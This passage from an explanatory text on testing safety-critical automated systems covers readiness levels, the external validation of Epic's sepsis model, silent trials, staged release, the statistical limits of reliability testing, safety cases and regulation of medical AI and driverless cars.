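| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The camera and the braking software work together on a test track |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The mayor rides around the grounds on a dry morning |
| 7 | A prototype works in the target environment | The shuttle runs at all the hours and in all the weather it is meant for |
| 8 | Tests and demonstrations qualify the finished system | The final version passes its 200-trip test |
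| 9 | Successful missions prove the system | The shuttle has carried patients in ordinary service for months |

Cummings argues that people most often confuse levels 6 and 7, because "relevant" and "realistic" sound nearly the same. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, considers the risk of developing a product acceptable once the technology has worked in its final form in a realistic environment. It examined military technologies that their programmes had rated at level 7 when they were at level 6, and found that 60% of the cost growth came after production started.

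In 2021 Cummings put driverless cars at technology readiness level 6. They had given impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California, but they could not work reliably in rain, snow or low sun, or on roads with faded paint. They were also not in their final form, since manufacturers kept bringing out new laser sensors, and each one meant retraining the software that interprets its signals.

Cummings also noticed that none of the nine readiness-level definitions contains the word "software". Boeing's 737 had flown for over fifty years and stood at level 9, so people assumed that new control software for the 737 MAX needed no separate assessment. She puts that software at level 5 or 6 and argues that a system is only as mature as its least mature part. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

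Cummings's broader claim, that AI should not work in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight, is more open to dispute. She divides human ability into four kinds, in order of rising uncertainty: practised skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, and a program can learn it from examples. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge, because the driver has to infer what the eye can't see. Cummings argued that machine learning lacks this kind of reasoning and therefore needs the oversight. Waymo's record since then shows that her claim was too strong for taxis on mapped streets in warm cities, whatever the software does in place of human inference.

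Her point that a level means little without the operating conditions has held up better. A Waymo is at level 9 in Phoenix and may be at level 6 in a Minneapolis snowstorm. The scale also has no failure rate, which is a weakness. One good trip in the right weather could count as level 7, although at 95% confidence it would rule out only failure rates above 95%.

### External validation and the sepsis alert

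External validation tests whether a program still works when people who didn't develop it try it on data from somewhere else. The best-known case concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient has it until it is well advanced.

Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on patients at their own hospital, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

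| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All hospital stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet and 0.5 for guessing. The model identified 183 patients whose doctors were slow to give antibiotics, the group its alerts could help most, but staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of them.

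In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre, Malcom reports Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering laboratory tests or antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Antibiotic prescriptions were also among its inputs, so if a doctor suspected an infection and prescribed an antibiotic, the score could rise and count as a good prediction. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

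Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. That is fair to Epic, but under either definition, a warning is of little use if it arrives after the doctor already suspects sepsis. Later studies make it unlikely that the one hospital's result was bad luck. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* concludes that Epic's models performed worse and varied more in outside validations than the company's own figures implied. According to TechTarget, the review covered 22 such validations, and the sepsis model had a pooled area under the curve of 0.65.

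### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits in four American health systems as they happened. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Two of the researchers, Wong and Singh, had also worked on the 2021 test, which makes bias toward Epic less likely.

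Results varied widely between hospitals, which the averages don't show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Emory's setting, the alert in Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of cases. When each hospital's alert was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at the hospital in Oregon.

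The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour but had no blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%. This may be too harsh, since many of those patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alert.

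A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of the model on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. Most researchers use one score per patient, usually the highest. By that method, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

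Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner. They stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. When the researchers simulated this, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, because early false alarms had muted later, correct ones. The Boston hospitals used Epic's general version, without local training. With local training, Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged every score against the next 12 hours, so local training probably explains part of the gap.

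In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Neither study measured whether the alert saves lives.

### Silent running

The Boston hospitals were running the new model silently, meaning it scored real patients but no doctor saw the scores. This is safe, and it also prevents the alerts from affecting the outcomes used to judge them. Doctors who see an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics because of it. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help bring about the diagnosis it predicted. An alert can also be counted as false because prompt treatment stopped the sepsis.

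*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much silent running can reveal. A program at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its area under the curve was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the area fell to 0.50, and the program labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

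The new infants were younger, and more of them had the problem on the right side, but giving the program each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the area only to 0.51. The cause was the file format. The original pictures were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference that a doctor would hardly notice. When the researchers saved the new pictures as JPEGs, the area rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the program and tested it on a fresh group of patients, where the area reached 0.91. They needed a fresh group because they had used the earlier one to find the fault, so success on it would have proved little.

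The repaired program found about 97% of the obstructed kidneys but still flagged 46% of the others, so only about one flagged kidney in five had an obstruction. Kwong and colleagues could learn this without sending any child for an unnecessary procedure.

Silent running can also show that a threshold is out of date, as it did for Google's breast-screening program in London, but it can't show what people will do with the model's answers. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent running as a safe way to measure how a model behaves outside its training conditions, but still regards randomised trials as the way to find out whether patients benefit.

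*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the program's answers against what was actually wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that there are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting a tool.

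Silent testing also raises an ethical problem. In the Nairobi clinics, AI Consult generated red warnings about a young adult who later died, without showing them to clinicians. Researchers should decide before a silent test how they will respond if the program raises an alarm that looks right.

### Release in stages

After silent running, the organisers have to let the system affect people. Starting small limits the harm, provided they write down beforehand what will make them stop. For example, the hospital could begin with 300 shuttle trips with an attendant on board and agree to stop at the fourth failure.

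| True failure rate | Chance that the rule stops the shuttle within 300 trips |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 3% | 98% |

The rule nearly always stops a shuttle that fails on 3% of trips, on average after about 133 trips, and seldom stops one that fails on 0.5%. For failure rates in between, whether it stops the shuttle depends largely on chance. A stricter limit would stop more bad shuttles but also more good ones, so the hospital has to decide which error is worse. It should do so before the first trip, because after the fourth failure someone will probably argue that the failure was a special case. The Swedish breast-screening researchers also fixed their safety limit in advance.

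Passing this stage would show that the shuttle is probably not terrible on those roads, at those hours, with an attendant. Removing the attendant or adding a busier road changes the conditions, so the count has to start again.

The choice of which events count toward a limit also affects how people behave. If every takeover by the attendant brings the trial closer to ending, attendants may hesitate to take over, as some Uber employees feared they would. It is better to count the situations in which the shuttle would have caused harm without the attendant. Engineers can often reconstruct these from the recordings. Someone has to keep counting after full release, because patients, cameras and working habits change.

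### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

These steps can establish failure rates of about one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but some systems need far lower rates. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that a similarly strict requirement for safety-critical systems prompted their best-known paper.

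By the rule of three, a single unit would have to run without a failure for three billion hours, about 342,000 years, before anyone could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour. A thousand units running day and night would need 342 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways to avoid such long tests and concluded that none of them works.

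One way is to watch failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and to extend the trend into the future. But a clean record supports only a modest forecast. Take someone who begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. Forecasting a billion failure-free hours with any confidence requires either a record of roughly that length or other evidence about the system.

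The other way is redundancy. Suppose two teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is better than the target of 10^-9 failures per hour. The pair meets the target as long as no more than one in 10,000 failures of the first version coincides with a failure of the second. To confirm that by testing, the engineers would need to see about 30,000 failures of the first version with no coincidence. At one failure per 100,000 hours, this takes three billion hours, the same as before.

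Butler and Finelli therefore held that experiments cannot establish independence at these rates. There is also reason to doubt that separately written versions fail independently. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, perhaps because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures may well fail on the same inputs too.

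Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability demanded of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level while recognising that such testing can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

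Aircraft software works very well in practice, but its makers keep it simple enough for engineers to inspect line by line, and they restrict what it does. Nobody can inspect a large neural network this way, so the makers of AI systems have less evidence to rely on beyond what tests can show.

### Safety cases

Since test results aren't enough on their own, engineers combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital might claim that its shuttle is acceptably safe within its operating conditions. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the shuttle stops for any pedestrian in its path. For each, it would give evidence, such as track tests with dummies, and explain why that evidence is enough. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the dummies were all standing,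 so the tests don't show that the shuttle would stop for a patient who has fallen.

Li and colleagues report that the SAE panel wanted this kind of layered evidence for machines in open surroundings. It would include scenario tests, simulation, operating data, monitoring during operation, and a safe fallback for failures. Hospitals have begun to compile such evidence for AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that ran a chest X-ray program silently and used the results in the safety case that the NHS asks of hospitals deploying new software.

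UL 4600 is one of two standards that guide this work for driverless vehicles. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Koopman as principal author. It sets out what a company's safety case must cover, including the operating conditions, machine learning, maintenance and the people around the vehicle, but it sets no required mileage or passing mark. A company must also choose measurements that would show if its safety argument was wrong, and keep collecting them once the vehicles are on the road.

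ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg is an example, since its software did what its engineers had built it to do. The standard sorts situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the engineers know about them, and it calls for the company to reduce both the known and the unknown dangerous situations. The unknown ones are harder to reduce. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how often a system will meet a kind of situation it hasn't met before. If a self-driving shuttle has recorded 2,000 events, and 40 of them were of kinds that occurred only once, then about 40/2,000, or 2%, of future events will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

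A safety case can organise evidence but can't supply it, and the people who write one usually want approval. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment to help prevent this, which works better if the assessor is free to reject the safety case.

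### What regulators ask for

A regulator can insist on any of these steps, and what regulators actually require varies a great deal.

The FDA requires more evidence for riskier medical devices. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and for an AI program, laboratory tests and tests on stored images may be enough. A device with no such predecessor follows a different route, as IDx-DR did in 2018 after its trial in 900 people. The highest-risk devices normally need clinical trials. The FDA has authorized well over a thousand AI-enabled devices, the great majority by showing substantial equivalence.

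The FDA also has a process for software that changes after testing. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes its future updates and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the tests in the plan are hard enough that a bad update would fail them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had no reported testing on patients. The figures don't give a rate of harm, because a recall is often only a software correction and large companies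 may be better at spotting and reporting faults. But earlier testing might well have found the faults that appeared within a year.

Some medical software doesn't go through this system. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise doctors, as long as the doctor can independently check the reasons for the advice. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis alert years before 2024, when the FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis. Singh thought his results pointed to a need for more oversight.

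The United States has not required driverless cars to pass a federal driving test. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet standards for parts such as brakes and mirrors, and must report certain crashes. States decide who may operate. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service, and in 2025 its motor-vehicle department proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, almost twenty times the human rate in Austin, so the requirement could identify little more than cars that are plainly unready.

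Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, instead of requiring them to drive a set distance. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reading their phones.

The Act also makes it an offence for a business to use certain reserved terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving, or to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. A company that released a film like Tesla's of 2016 in Britain, with its caption about the car driving itself, would clearly risk breaking this rule. A claim to be "10 times safer" need not confuse anyone about who is driving, so it would fall under ordinary consumer law. The government consulted on the reserved terms in 2025 and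 plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### The cost of waiting

All these steps take time, and people die in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. Across hundreds of possible futures, they compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly every future, even in the short run. Over 30 years, waiting never clearly saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release saves lives sooner, and the cars also improve faster because they gather more experience.

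Nobody would know, however, that the cars were 10% safer. Kalra herself had shown, with Paddock, that proving a 20% lower death rate takes 11 billion miles of driving. The same formula gives about 51 billion miles for 10%, or over 300 years at Waymo's recent pace. The decision is therefore whether to release cars that are probably a little safer but possibly worse. Suppose they replace a tenth of driving in the United States, where about 40,000 people die on the roads each year. If they are 10% safer, they save about 400 lives a year, and if they are really 20% more dangerous, they cause about 800 more deaths. Releasing them can be expected to save lives only if the chance that they are safer exceeds two in three, which an impressive demonstration can't establish.

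Kalra and Groves could answer that a mistake need not be permanent. A fleet with a death rate 20% above the human rate would cause about 110 extra deaths over 51 billion miles, and by then the higher rate would very probably be detectable. That is a terrible number of deaths, though far smaller than half a million. The answer is strong if a regulator monitors the deaths and is willing to withdraw the cars, which is staged release on a national scale.

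Another objection concerns who bears the risk. A new system can save drivers and passengers but kill more pedestrians, who never agreed to take part and may consider this unfair even if average safety improves.

An accident can also destroy trust in driverless cars. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented the car's safety, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. If releasing cars that are only nearly ready leads to a ban, the delay may lead to more deaths than careful testing would have. This risk is hard to model, and Cruise's failure did not end the industry, since Waymo kept expanding.

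The case against waiting grows stronger as evidence accumulates. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same cities. If a city with similar streets and weather delays a service of ten million miles a year, it would have about 31 more injury crashes each year. Officials can weigh that number against their doubts about Waymo's data. They can't make this calculation for a company that has only shown them a demonstration, because a demonstration doesn't give them a failure rate.
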